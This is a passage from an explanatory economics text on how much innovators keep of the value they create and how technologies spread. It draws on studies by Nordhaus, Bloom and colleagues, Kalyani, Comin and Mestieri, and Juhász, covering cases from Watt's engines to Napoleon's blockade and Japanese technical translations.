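A simple calculation gives an upper limit to the partners' share of the gain. Suppose that every user of the improved engine paid a third of the savings for 25 years and nothing afterwards. With constant annual savings for ever and a discount rate of 10 percent, the partners' share would be 31 percent. With savings that grew by 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be only 7 percent, because most of the value would arrive after 1800. The true share was lower still, since the fee covered only saved fuel and not what steam later made possible.

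### Wages during the cotton boom

When machines made yarn cheap, handloom cotton weavers had more to weave and were relatively well paid. They lost out after factories began to use power looms. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarises research on this by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820 they earned 25 percent less. Adjusted for prices, their wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling.

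The British cotton industry grew from 1 percent of GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7 percent by 1813, and in the mid-1810s cotton made up 42 percent of the value of exports.

Hundreds of thousands of people stayed in handloom weaving anyway. Many disliked the factories, where conditions were dangerous and workers had little control over their time. The factories also grew too slowly at first to hire many weavers, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

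The power loom may not fully explain the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. In 1820, when their pay had already collapsed, they still outnumbered all cotton factory workers by two to one, and their numbers did not begin to fall until the 1830s. If machines alone had driven down their wages, jobs would probably have disappeared sooner. Too many people competing for the same work probably contributed.

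The summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research also reports that factory owners made huge profits from mechanised weaving. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary profit rates Clark cites, although those were for firms in spinning and handloom weaving. Owners could also have made large total profits by investing more and more capital at an ordinary rate of return, in which case they gained from the boom without earning much rent.

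British workers as a whole did better in the long run than the weavers, though their real wages stagnated at first. Clark estimates that output per person grew 73 percent between 1760 and 1860, and cites an estimate that real wages rose about 44 percent between 1770 and 1860. On these figures, workers gained in absolute terms while a growing share of income went to the owners of capital and land. People also gained as buyers. Clark attributes most of the income growth in the south of England, which industrialised little, to cheaper textiles, iron and coal from the north.

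Some workers wanted machines kept running because their jobs depended on them. In October 1787 some 400 Cornish copper miners gathered to pull down the house of one of Boulton's associates. O'Sullivan explains that they were angry because Boulton and Watt's engines had stopped, and they could not mine without pumps.

### Electrical companies and their customers

Thomas Edison's main patent on his light bulb was secure for only about two years, because an American appeals court upheld it in 1892 and it expired in 1894. Also in 1892, his company merged with a competitor, Thomson-Houston, to form General Electric, and most of the new company's managers came from Thomson-Houston. George Westinghouse backed alternating current, which became the standard way of distributing electricity, but he lost control of his company after the financial panic of 1907.

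General Electric lasted because it kept improving the bulb. It patented better filaments and licensed the patents to Westinghouse on condition that Westinghouse sold its bulbs at prices General Electric set. The US Supreme Court allowed this arrangement in 1926. A firm can therefore keep earning rents for decades if it replaces each expiring advantage with a new one, though it has to keep paying for the research.

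Local electricity suppliers were usually monopolies, so they could have kept a large part of the gain. From 1907 American states began setting up commissions to limit prices to what would give suppliers a fair return on their capital. The average household price fell from about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1920 to less than 4 cents in 1940, according to official US statistics. After adjusting for the general fall in prices, electricity became about a quarter cheaper. This doesn't show how the gain was split, because a supplier whose costs fell even faster could have cut its prices and still earned more.

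### Nordhaus's estimate for the whole economy

Individual companies can't show what innovators keep on average. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that average for the United States from 1948 to 2001, excluding farming. He defines Schumpeterian profits as rents from innovation, so a company that earns only an ordinary return on its research has none.

Suppose that a new process cuts the cost of a product from 100 to 90. If the innovator keeps 7 percent of the saving, the price falls to 90.7. Imitation then pushes it closer to 90. Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators keep part of each saving, profit margins should be higher when productivity is growing faster. If they keep nothing, productivity growth should have no effect on margins. With steady productivity growth of h a year, a first-year share of α and erosion at a rate of λ, innovation adds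 this much to prices as a fraction of costs:

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha h}{\lambda - h}$$

If the share is 7 percent in the first year and erodes by 20 percent a year, and productivity grows by 1 percent a year, the margin is less than 0.4 percent of costs.

Nordhaus estimated the first-year share by comparing official productivity figures with the income of capital owners relative to total costs. He did this eight ways, using yearly figures or ten-year averages, levels or changes, and two forms of the equation. The estimates ran from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, and he chose 7 percent as the central value. He could not estimate the erosion rate from the same data, so he assumed 20 percent a year, which is consistent with data on how long owners keep renewing their patents.

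From these two figures he got his overall estimate of 2.2 percent. The erosion formula from the theory section gives the same answer if the discount rate is about 9.2 percent:

$$s = 0.07 \times \frac{0.092}{0.092 + 0.20} \approx 2.2\%$$

At a discount rate of 10 percent it gives 2.3 percent. Nordhaus did use 10 percent, but he also assumed that the economy grows by 3 percent a year, which lowers the innovator's share:

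$$s = 0.07 \times \frac{0.10 - 0.03}{0.10 - 0.03 + 0.20} \approx 1.8\%$$

So the published figure doesn't quite follow from his stated assumptions. It does if the first-year share is 8.3 percent, the average of his eight estimates, instead of 7 percent. The discrepancy is small compared with his range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

The assumed erosion rate affects the innovator's overall share much less than the first-year share. If innovators lose their profits more slowly, the same observed profits imply that they started with a smaller share. In the first of Nordhaus's eight versions, the first-year share is 3.9 percent with erosion of 10 percent a year and 15.7 percent with erosion of 40 percent. At a 10 percent discount rate, without growth, the overall share is 2.0 percent with the slower erosion and 3.1 percent with the faster.

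A more serious problem is that profits and productivity both rise in booms and fall in recessions, even without new inventions, which could make innovators' share look too large. Ten-year averages should reduce this problem, and they gave higher estimates, but 53 years of data contain only about five separate decades. The data also combine effects from different countries, since American productivity benefits from foreign inventions and American inventors earn money abroad. And when official statistics miss the value of new products, they understate the total gain, so innovators' true share may be even smaller.

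An average share of 2.2 percent is also compatible with some innovators becoming very rich. Suppose 100 innovations are equally valuable. If the owners of two keep all the value their innovations create and the owners of the other 98 earn nothing above a normal return, the average is 2 percent. Nordhaus contrasts drug companies, which seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new products, with farming, where productivity grew quickly and profits stayed low.

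### Did computing firms keep more?

Investors in the late 1990s were betting that computing firms would keep far more than this. Nordhaus imagined a computing and internet sector that made up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy and whose productivity suddenly began to grow by 15 percent a year. If its firms could keep 90 percent of the gains with little erosion, their value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. (A footnote to the calculation gives the share as half, not 90 percent.) If they kept 7 percent, the rise would be only $410 billion.

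In a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the stock market bubble on the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to make gold cheaply would commit this fallacy if he expected to sell it at the old price, because gold would no longer be scarce.

Nordhaus was right about many of the companies of 2000, when the industries he classed as the new economy lost a combined $8 billion. But some of the survivors became enormous. Apple and Microsoft were together worth more than $6 trillion at the end of 2024, although a dollar bought much less then than in 2000. Their value includes ordinary returns on capital and profits from customers worldwide, so it can't be compared directly with Nordhaus's $410 billion. Still, profits on this scale do not look as if they eroded rapidly.

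Margins rose in the rest of the economy too. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American firm's markup over marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Most of the increase came from firms that already had high markups, while the typical firm's markup hardly changed. High markups don't necessarily mean high rents. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a software firm needs a high markup to recover its costs.

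Leonid Kogan and three co-authors (2017) used stock prices to measure what innovators earn, looking at how a company's shares moved when it received an American patent between 1926 and 2010. The median patent was worth about $3 million in 1982 dollars and the average about $10 million, because a minority were very valuable. They found that a firm tends to shrink when its competitors innovate, so part of a patent's value to its owner is money taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the total gain.

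Jason Dedrick, Kenneth Kraemer and Greg Linden calculated how the price of Apple's products was divided among everyone who helped make and sell them. A 2005 video iPod sold for $299. Apple's gross margin was about $80, and distributors and shops took about $75. The most expensive part, a hard drive from the Japanese company Toshiba, cost about $73, of which roughly $20 was Toshiba's gross margin. Assembly in China cost only a few dollars.

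The same three economists estimated that Apple did even better with the iPhone 4 of 2010, keeping about 58 percent of the price, while Chinese labour received less than 2 percent. Trade statistics counted the full factory price of each phone as a Chinese export, although most of the profit went to an American company. In Teece's terms, Apple owned the scarce assets (its designs, software and brand), while many firms could have done the assembly.

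Apple's 58 percent is a share of the price, whereas Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is a share of the total gain, including consumer surplus. If a phone costs $600, Apple keeps $350 and the buyer would have paid $1,600, then the buyer gains $1,000 and Apple's share of their combined gain is 26 percent. Apple also has to pay for research and marketing out of its $350, which reduces its rent further. The phone also depended on decades of work by other innovators on chips, batteries, radio and the internet.

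Users' gains are especially hard to measure when the product is free. In 2004 Nordhaus used encyclopedias to show how computing destroys profits by letting anyone copy and distribute, at almost no cost, what had once required a huge investment. Microsoft closed Encarta, one of his examples, in 2009, when most people were using Wikipedia. The change shows up in company accounts as lost sales, even though readers gained a larger, free encyclopedia.

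Computing seems to have slowed the erosion of profits for a few firms without stopping it. The industry has earned large profits for longer than any one leading firm has. IBM dominated large computers and launched its personal computer in 1981, but Microsoft and Intel made most of the lasting profit from that design. When people moved to phones, Apple gained more than either of them.

An innovator that starts with a small share of the value can't end up with a large one just by losing it more slowly. If it starts with 7 percent and loses 5 percent of that share each year, it keeps 4.7 percent of the total value at a 10 percent discount rate. With no erosion, it would still keep only 7 percent. To end up with a quarter of the value, it could start with 30 percent and lose 2 percent of that share each year. Apple may have come close to that with the iPhone, but most computing firms have not.

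## Statistics on how far and how fast technologies spread

Wills and account books show how much innovators kept, but seldom who got the rest or when. To find out, economists use datasets on thousands of firms, millions of patents and job advertisements, and two centuries of technology use in more than a hundred countries. Most of the return on research goes to firms other than the one that did it, while skilled work stays for decades near the places where a technology began. Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to, but use them far less than rich countries do. Most of this evidence is correlational, though changes in tax law and the deaths of inventors provide firmer evidence on a few points.

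### Knowledge gained and customers lost

When a firm does research, some other firms learn from it and become more productive, while others lose customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close American firms are in technology and in the market. Firms that patent in the same fields can learn from each other, and firms that sell in the same industries compete. Many pairs are close in only one way. For instance, a maker of phone chips and a maker of hospital scanners may use similar electronics but have no customers in common.

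Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 listed firms instead of 705 and extended it from 2001 to 2015. For each firm they recorded the share of its patents in each of 426 technology classes. If $T_i$ is firm i's list of shares, the closeness of firms i and j is

$$\text{closeness}_{ij} = \frac{T_i \cdot T_j}{\sqrt{T_i \cdot T_i}\,\sqrt{T_j \cdot T_j}}$$

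where the dot means multiplying two lists class by class and adding up the results. Firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and firms with no class in common score 0. If one firm splits its patents evenly between two classes and another has all its patents in the first, they score 0.71. Lucking and colleagues multiplied every other firm's accumulated research spending by its closeness, and the sum is the pool of knowledge a firm can draw on. They built a second pool from overlaps in sales, to represent research by rivals.

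When a firm's knowledge pool grows by 10 percent, its output rises by about 2.3 percent with the same labour, capital and research of its own. When the pool of rivals' research grows by 10 percent, the firm's productivity hardly changes, but its market value falls by about 0.8 percent relative to its fixed capital. From estimates like these, Lucking and colleagues calculated the yearly return on an extra dollar of research, first to society and then to the firm that pays for it:

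$$\text{social return} = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7\%$$

$$\text{private return} = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.5 \times 0.086) = 13.6\%$$

The 2.345 is the median firm's ratio of yearly sales to accumulated research. The 0.015 measures how much a firm's research raises its own output, and the 0.231 measures how much it raises other firms' output. The 0.086 measures how much it lowers rivals' market value. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of that loss comes from output shifting to the innovating firm. An extra dollar of research therefore adds about 58 cents a year to total output and 14 cents to the output of the firm that spent it. The original study's figures were 55 and 21 cents.

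The firm takes about 10 of its 14 cents from rivals, which adds nothing to the total. The remaining 3.5 cents are about 6 percent of the new output. That happens to be close to the 7 percent that Nordhaus estimated innovators keep in the first year, though he used profits and cost savings rather than sales.

These results could be misleading if something else drives both research and sales. When demand for batteries rises, for example, all battery firms may do more research and sell more, even if none of them learns from the others. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in state and federal tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons that had little to do with demand. When they use only this variation, the knowledge pool's effect on productivity is slightly larger than before, but its effect on market value falls by two-thirds, probably because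 some of the apparent effect came from a boom shared by all the firms in a field. The estimated social return depends on the productivity effect, so it still holds.

The size of the gap between social and private returns is less certain than its direction. The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they work in technological niches. It also leaves out consumer surplus and most gains to unlisted and foreign firms, so the true social return may be higher. The gap was about as wide in 2015 as in 1985, even though the internet had come into general use in between. Innovation Growth Lab's 2026 evidence review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment*, still finds that social returns significantly exceed private ones.

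Both studies relate a firm's results to all the research that other firms had accumulated by the year before. Neither tracks individual inventions, so they don't show how quickly the gains leave a firm.

### Do patents cite their neighbours?

The economist Paul Krugman complained in 1991 that flows of knowledge "leave no paper trail". Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson replied in 1993 that patents do leave one (Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück, 2023, *Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers*). A patent cites earlier patents and lists its inventors' home towns, so researchers can check whether inventors tend to cite their neighbours.

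Some citations to a patent would come from nearby even if distance made no difference. If Detroit produces 10 percent of all patents in a field, for example, about 10 percent of the citations to a Detroit patent in that field would be expected to come from Detroit anyway. To account for this, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson paired each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same broad technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. They began with about 2,400 patents from 1975 and 1980, which had received almost 10,000 citations by the end of 1989. Even excluding citations by the original patent's owner, the citing patents were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the original.

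Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology classes were too broad. Suppose one class covers both car brakes and lift brakes, and most car-brake inventors live around Detroit. A patent that cites a Detroit car brake is probably for another car brake, and so probably comes from Detroit too. Its control may well be a lift brake from somewhere else. The citation then looks local even if nobody learned anything from a neighbour. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched patents by much narrower subclasses, the local effect within the United States disappeared. But they found only 2,122 controls that met their strictest standard.

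*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reran the test on every suitable American patent from four different years, 38,000 to 80,000 per year, and on the citations these patents received over roughly the next ten years. The table gives the percentage of citing patents and of controls that came from the same area as the original patent. An area is one of 17 large metropolitan areas or the rest of a state.

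| Original patents granted in | Citing patents | Controls from the same broad class | Controls from the same narrow subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 1986 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 1996 | 11.9% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 2006 | 14.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

The critics were right about 1976, because the difference between 8.1 and 7.3 percent is not statistically significant. From 1986 on, citations are significantly more local than even the narrowest controls, and the gap grows. California accounts for much of the increase, but the gap also grows in the rest of the country. National borders also came to matter more. Of the patents that cited the 2006 group, 78 percent came from the United States, compared with 58 percent of the narrow controls. For the 1976 group, the figures were 66 and 61 percent.

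The narrow comparison also has a weakness, because Kwon and colleagues found narrow controls for only 43 percent of the patents citing the 2006 group but calculated the citing rate from all of them. The two columns therefore partly describe different inventions. Narrow controls can also hide real spillovers. If inventors learn from their neighbours, a town's inventors will end up working in the same subclasses, and the controls will be local for the same reason as the citations.

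Balsmeier and colleagues compared citations to the same patent from around different inventors' homes, without using controls. They found 1,621 patents on which exactly one inventor had died between the application and the grant, and whose other inventors all lived in different cities from the one who died. Because each comparison is within a single patent, differences in technology can't explain the result. Within 20 miles, the patents received 26 percent fewer citations around the dead inventor's home than around the survivors' homes. The difference faded with distance and was no longer significant beyond 60 miles. Where the nearest survivor lived at least 500 miles away, the difference was 71 percent.

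This comes close to showing cause and effect, as long as inventors aren't more likely to die in places that would have produced few citations anyway. The inventors who died were older on average than the survivors, but restricting the sample to deaths at 60 or younger gave similar results. Most of the knowledge recorded in patents spreads beyond a person's daily contacts, with only 19 percent of citations coming from within 20 miles of an inventor. Balsmeier and colleagues therefore estimate that a death reduced total citations by only about 5 percent.

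University knowledge also spreads unevenly. Belenzon and Schankerman (2010), in *Spreading the Word*, found that citations to university patents fall sharply with distance up to about 100 miles. State borders further reduce citations to these patents, but not to scientific publications.

### How long pioneer regions keep the jobs

Job advertisements come closer to measuring income than citations do, because a citation shows that someone used an idea but not that anyone earned money from it. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) searched American patents filed between 1976 and 2014 for phrases that had not existed before 1970, and used Wikipedia to discard those that did not describe technologies. This left 1,286 technologies, including smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned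 at least one of them. In a check of 1,000 such advertisements, 91 percent of the mentions concerned something the employee would do.

To identify the technologies that mattered most to business, Kalyani and colleagues counted mentions in earnings calls, where executives of listed companies answer investors' questions. Only 276 technologies were mentioned more than 100 times, but they accounted for 77 percent of the advertisements. The researchers define a technology's pioneer locations as the urban areas that did most of its early patenting. Silicon Valley and the cities from Boston to Washington make up 56 percent of the pioneer locations for these 276 technologies.

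To see how jobs spread, Kalyani and colleagues divided each urban area's share of a technology's job advertisements by its share of all job advertisements. A value of 1 means the area has as many of these jobs as its size would predict. They then measured how much this ratio varied among 917 urban areas. When they followed the same technologies over time, the variation fell by 1.85 percent of its starting level each year, a rate that would bring it to zero after 54 years. When they compared older technologies with newer ones, using only the 276, it fell by 1.22 percent a year, which would bring it to zero after 82 years.

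Both totals are extrapolations, because there is little data on technologies more than 30 years old. They also depend on the decline, which looks linear so far, staying linear. If each decade instead removed 18.5 percent of the remaining variation, more than a third of the original variation would be left after 50 years. The finding that jobs spread slowly is much more certain than any date for when they will finish spreading.

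The jobs that spread are mostly the less skilled ones. Kalyani and colleagues measured skill by the share of people in the advertised occupation who have a college degree. That share is 57 percent when a technology first emerges, compared with 30 percent of all the people surveyed, and is still about 50 percent thirty years later. Jobs that involve using the technology move to other regions, while research, development and production stay in and around the pioneer regions, which keep a disproportionate share of the high-skilled jobs for about four decades.

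Pioneering a technology may not have caused the later jobs. Pioneer regions tend to have research universities and educated workers, which might have attracted skilled jobs even if the patents had come from elsewhere. The data count job openings rather than filled positions, and they miss jobs that the technologies destroyed. They also leave out pay and housing costs, so they don't show how much of the benefit goes to workers and how much to landlords.

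### Countries that have the technology but use it less

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed a way to estimate when technologies reached different countries, and applied it to 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, illustrate the idea with telephones. On a logarithmic scale, each country's telephone lines relative to its GDP follow a curve of nearly the same shape, which rises steeply and then flattens out. A curve further to the right means the telephone came later, and a lower curve means the country uses telephones less.

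The bend in the curve distinguishes late adoption from low use. A country that started late is still on the steep part when others have levelled off, while one that started on time but uses the technology little has also levelled off, at a lower height. Comin and Hobijn used the sideways shift of the curve to estimate the adoption lag, which is how many years a country's best version of a technology is behind the newest in the world. Comin and Mestieri added the vertical shift, which they call the intensity of adoption. They measure use relative to income, so a poor country doesn't score low merely because its people can afford fewer telephones.

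They applied this to 25 major technologies from the past two centuries in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 42 years, with lags at the slow end of the range about ten times as long as those at the fast end. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western countries, which here include Japan. The gap in lags between rich and poor countries is smaller for newer technologies than for older ones, but the gap in intensity is larger.

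This is how incomes can diverge even when every country has the technology. In a simplified version of the argument, the productivity gap between a rich and a poor country is

$$\text{gap} = m \times e^{gd}$$

Here m is how many times as intensively the rich country uses the technology as the poor country does, d is how many years later the poor country gets each new version, and g is the yearly improvement from one version to the next. Suppose g is 2 percent. If an old technology reached the poor country 40 years later and the rich country used it 1.2 times as intensively, the rich country is 2.7 times as productive with it. If a new technology arrived only 10 years later but the rich country uses it three times as intensively, the rich country is 3.7 times as productive with it, so the gap is wider despite the shorter delay.

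The formula also shows why delays widened productivity gaps more once technology began to improve quickly. If new versions raise productivity by 0.2 percent a year, a 40-year delay puts the leader 8 percent ahead. At 2 percent a year, it makes the leader more than twice as productive. Comin and Mestieri find that differences in adoption lags account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in how intensively countries used technologies account for the divergence in the twentieth.

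In 1820 average income per head in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average, and in 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of lags and intensity into a model of growth, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.9, from 1.9 to about 5.5. They describe this as 75 percent of the actual increase. They also point out that explanations based on trade have difficulty accounting for the divergence, because incomes kept diverging even though world trade collapsed with the First World War and did not regain its 1913 level until the 1970s.

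The 75 percent figure comes from an accounting exercise, and no experiment supports it. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. In their model, a country might make little use of a technology because of taxes, scarce credit, a lack of things the technology needs (such as roads for cars), or interest groups that block it. Some causes of low use would also reduce income in other ways. If weak courts discourage firms both from buying machines and from trading with strangers, the low use of machines will look more important than it is, and supplying more machines will help less than the model implies.

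### Comparing firms, regions and countries

No dataset follows the same technology from firm to region to country, so any comparison of speeds has to combine different measures. For firms, the best available indicator is how soon patents are cited. Of the citations that Balsmeier and colleagues counted, 31 percent came within 5 years of the patent's grant.

| | How fast it happens | What limits a causal claim |
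|---|---|---|
| Later inventors use a firm's knowledge | 59% of citations within 10 years, 80% within 15 | Citations don't show who earned money from the idea |
| Jobs spread beyond pioneer regions | Concentration 12 to 19% lower after 10 years | Universities and skilled workers may attract both patents and jobs |
| Technologies arrive in other countries | 42 years on average over two centuries, with the gap between rich and poor countries narrowing | The lags are estimates from fitted curves, not records of first use |
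| Other countries use them intensively | Non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level, with the gap widening | The same obstacles may reduce both technology use and income |

Other inventors take ten years to produce more than half of a patent's citations, and by then the related jobs have barely begun to spread. These findings are compatible because someone in another city can read a patent without being able to hire the people who understand it. A firm may also keep earning well from knowledge that has spread, as General Electric did from light bulbs.

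Within the United States, use of a technology spreads across the country, while the work of developing it stays in the regions that pioneered it. Between countries, use itself remains unequal long after the technology arrives. The availability of an AI model in a country is therefore weak evidence that the country is gaining much from it.

The average lag of 42 years is a poor forecast for a new technology because it includes inventions from the early nineteenth century, when lags were much longer. The intensity gap is the more worrying precedent for poor countries because it has grown while the lags have shrunk.

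## Natural experiments: blockades, export bans and forced licensing

Statistics on diffusion can't show whether poor countries use new technologies less because of foreign competition, missing know-how or something else, but natural experiments can help. These are events that affect some places, industries or firms more than others, for reasons unrelated to how they were already doing. If the more and less affected groups would otherwise have developed alike, the later difference between them measures the event's effect.

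Two episodes come fairly close to this ideal. Napoleon's blockade of Britain sheltered some French regions from British yarn and gave them a cotton industry that lasted for most of the nineteenth century. In 1956 the US government made AT&T license its patents free of charge, and other firms then invented more. French cotton mills, Japanese translations of technical books and Britain's export bans offer weaker comparisons, but they help explain why machines spread faster than the ability to use them well.

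### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, and Britain had about 18,000. In 1806 machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London, so French mills struggled to compete. That year Napoleon, whose navy was too weak to blockade British ports, closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods.

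Napoleon's blockade worked much better in the north than in the south. Britain controlled Gibraltar and Malta, and its merchants smuggled goods through both. Spain also opened to British trade after it rose against French rule in 1808. Yarn that had crossed the Channel now had to reach northern France by long and expensive detours.

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) used this difference to test the infant-industry argument, which holds that temporary protection from foreign rivals can make a new industry competitive. The argument is hard to test because governments may protect industries that would have succeeded anyway. But Napoleon wanted to hurt Britain, not to help French cotton. He disliked the industry because it depended on imported raw material, and he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

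Juhász (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reconstructs the trade routes from the ship movements in a newspaper, *Lloyd's List*. Because sea transport was cheap, a kilometre by sea counts as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this scale, the average department (the main French administrative district) was 379 kilometres from London before the wars and 1,055 kilometres away during them. Juhász then estimated

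$$S_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \gamma \ln D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where S is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand people in department i in year t, and D is the department's effective distance from London. The term α removes permanent differences between departments, δ removes changes that affected all of them equally, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. With data on 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, γ comes out at 33.11. Doubling a department's distance from London therefore added about 33.11 × ln 2, or 23 spindles per thousand people.

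Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. In 1803 the two departments with the most spindles were around Lyon, and by 1812 the top two were on the Channel coast. Mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning did not shift in the same way, so the war probably did not favour northern industry in general.

The northern advantage outlasted the blockade. For each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of protection, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six extra in 1887. The French industry grew about threefold from 1812 to 1840 and fivefold from 1812 to 1887, so the protected departments roughly kped their relative lead. They also had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but not in 1896. The spindle estimates for 1840 and 1887 are uncertain because the change in distance was often a statistically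 weak predictor of how many spindles a department had in 1812.

A larger limitation is that the study compares French departments only with each other, so it shows where the industry settled within France but not whether France as a whole gained. The protection clearly made yarn more expensive for some buyers. Between 1807 and 1810, yarn in the northern department of Eure cost two to three times the earlier London price, though more expensive raw cotton explains part of the difference.

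France continued to protect its textile industry after the blockade, banning British cotton and wool textiles until 1860 (Pseudoerasmus 2016, *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*). Pseudoerasmus quotes Crafts's finding that in the late 1850s French cotton spinners produced only about 40 percent as much per worker as British ones. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more, even though French wages were more than a third lower. Pseudoerasmus suspects that the long protection kept the industry backward.

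Cotton goods made up 7.5 percent of French exports by 1828, so some French firms did learn to compete abroad. Juhász replied to Pseudoerasmus that it is hard to see how France would otherwise have moved into factory production so early. Both can be right, because a few years of protection may have started the industry and several more decades may have let inefficient mills survive. In *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász also told the American Economic Association that the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that multinational firms now move technology and people far more easily.

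### Learning to run a cotton mill

French manufacturers who bought or copied a spinning machine still had to learn how to run a factory. People had previously spun cotton at home, and most of the new mill owners came from trade and banking. They had to work out how to carry power to every floor, place machines in sequence, prevent fires and pay people whose work depended on everyone else's.

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares 340 French spinning mills in 1806 with 528 around 1840. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2.

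The comparison industries were metallurgy and paper milling. Both also adopted new British technology in this period, but they had operated in centralised plants for centuries and did not need to reorganise.

| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
| Yearly growth in output per worker until about 1840 | 2.42% | 2.35% | 0.72% |
| Plants that survived until about 1840 | 5% | 37.7% | 11.8% |

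At cotton's growth rate, productivity slightly more than doubles in 34 years. (The paper's total of 82 percent is a difference in logarithms.) Productivity in metallurgy grew almost as fast, but it rose in good and bad plants alike. In cotton, it grew by 3.9 percent a year at the 10th percentile and by only 1.0 percent at the 90th. Most of the gain came from the disappearance of very bad mills, which new mills replaced.

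Poor building layouts may help explain why so many mills failed. Among 59 mills whose dimensions survive, those founded before 1820 had up to seven floors, and their floor plans ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills mostly had around three floors and an oblong plan. Owners could not easily change a bad layout, but people building new mills could copy a better one. In 1806, mills less than three years old were considerably more productive than older mills, even after adjusting for the type of machine. Mills close to one of the best mills also tended to be more productive in 1806, but this link was much weaker in 1840.

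This comparison is weaker than the blockade study because nothing outside the industry determined which plants had to reorganise. The three initial surveys also come from different years, and the surviving floor plans probably overrepresent large, successful mills. Juhász and colleagues infer that good practice spread from mill to mill, but they don't observe anyone learning. Still, differences in water power or access to coal don't explain the pattern, and young metallurgy plants had no similar advantage over old ones.

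If the interpretation is right, the first firms to adopt even an excellent general-purpose technology can lose money on it, because they pay for experiments whose results later entrants use for free. Spillovers can therefore take gains from early users as well as inventors.

### Technical books in Japanese

French mill owners could visit their neighbours or hire people who had worked in British mills. That was much harder in Japan, where there was also little technical writing to learn from before the 1870s. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses library catalogues to count technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

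Translation into Japanese was difficult because the language lacked words for the new technologies. A government institute therefore produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. They called the telegraph *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message".

Private publishers had little reason to pay for technical translations, because rivals could paraphrase them. The state paid instead, and 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Only 8 Western technical books appeared in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 there were 608. Including original works, Japanese had more technical books by 1890 than any language except English and French.

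Japan's exports changed at about the same time. Manufactured goods made up around a quarter of them from 1868 to 1883 and around 60 percent by 1896. Two national trends that coincide are weak evidence that one caused the other, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of each industry's English technical manuals matched British patents from 1780 to 1852. The match was close for textiles and weak for charcoal. Their measure leaves out which books the Japanese translated, because translators might have favoured industries that were already growing.

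Between 1880 and 1910, a Japanese industry whose score was one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points faster per year and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared only after 1890, when Japanese readers had a large technical literature. It was weaker in places where people spoke one of the four main European technical languages, and absent on average elsewhere.

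Cheap labour could have helped Japan in textiles, which score highly on the measure, but other low-wage Asian economies do not show the pattern. The Japanese government's other policies are harder to rule out as an explanation. It hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, sent students abroad and made elementary school compulsory. Boys' enrolment rose from about 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890. These policies would have helped the same industries as the books did, at roughly the same time.

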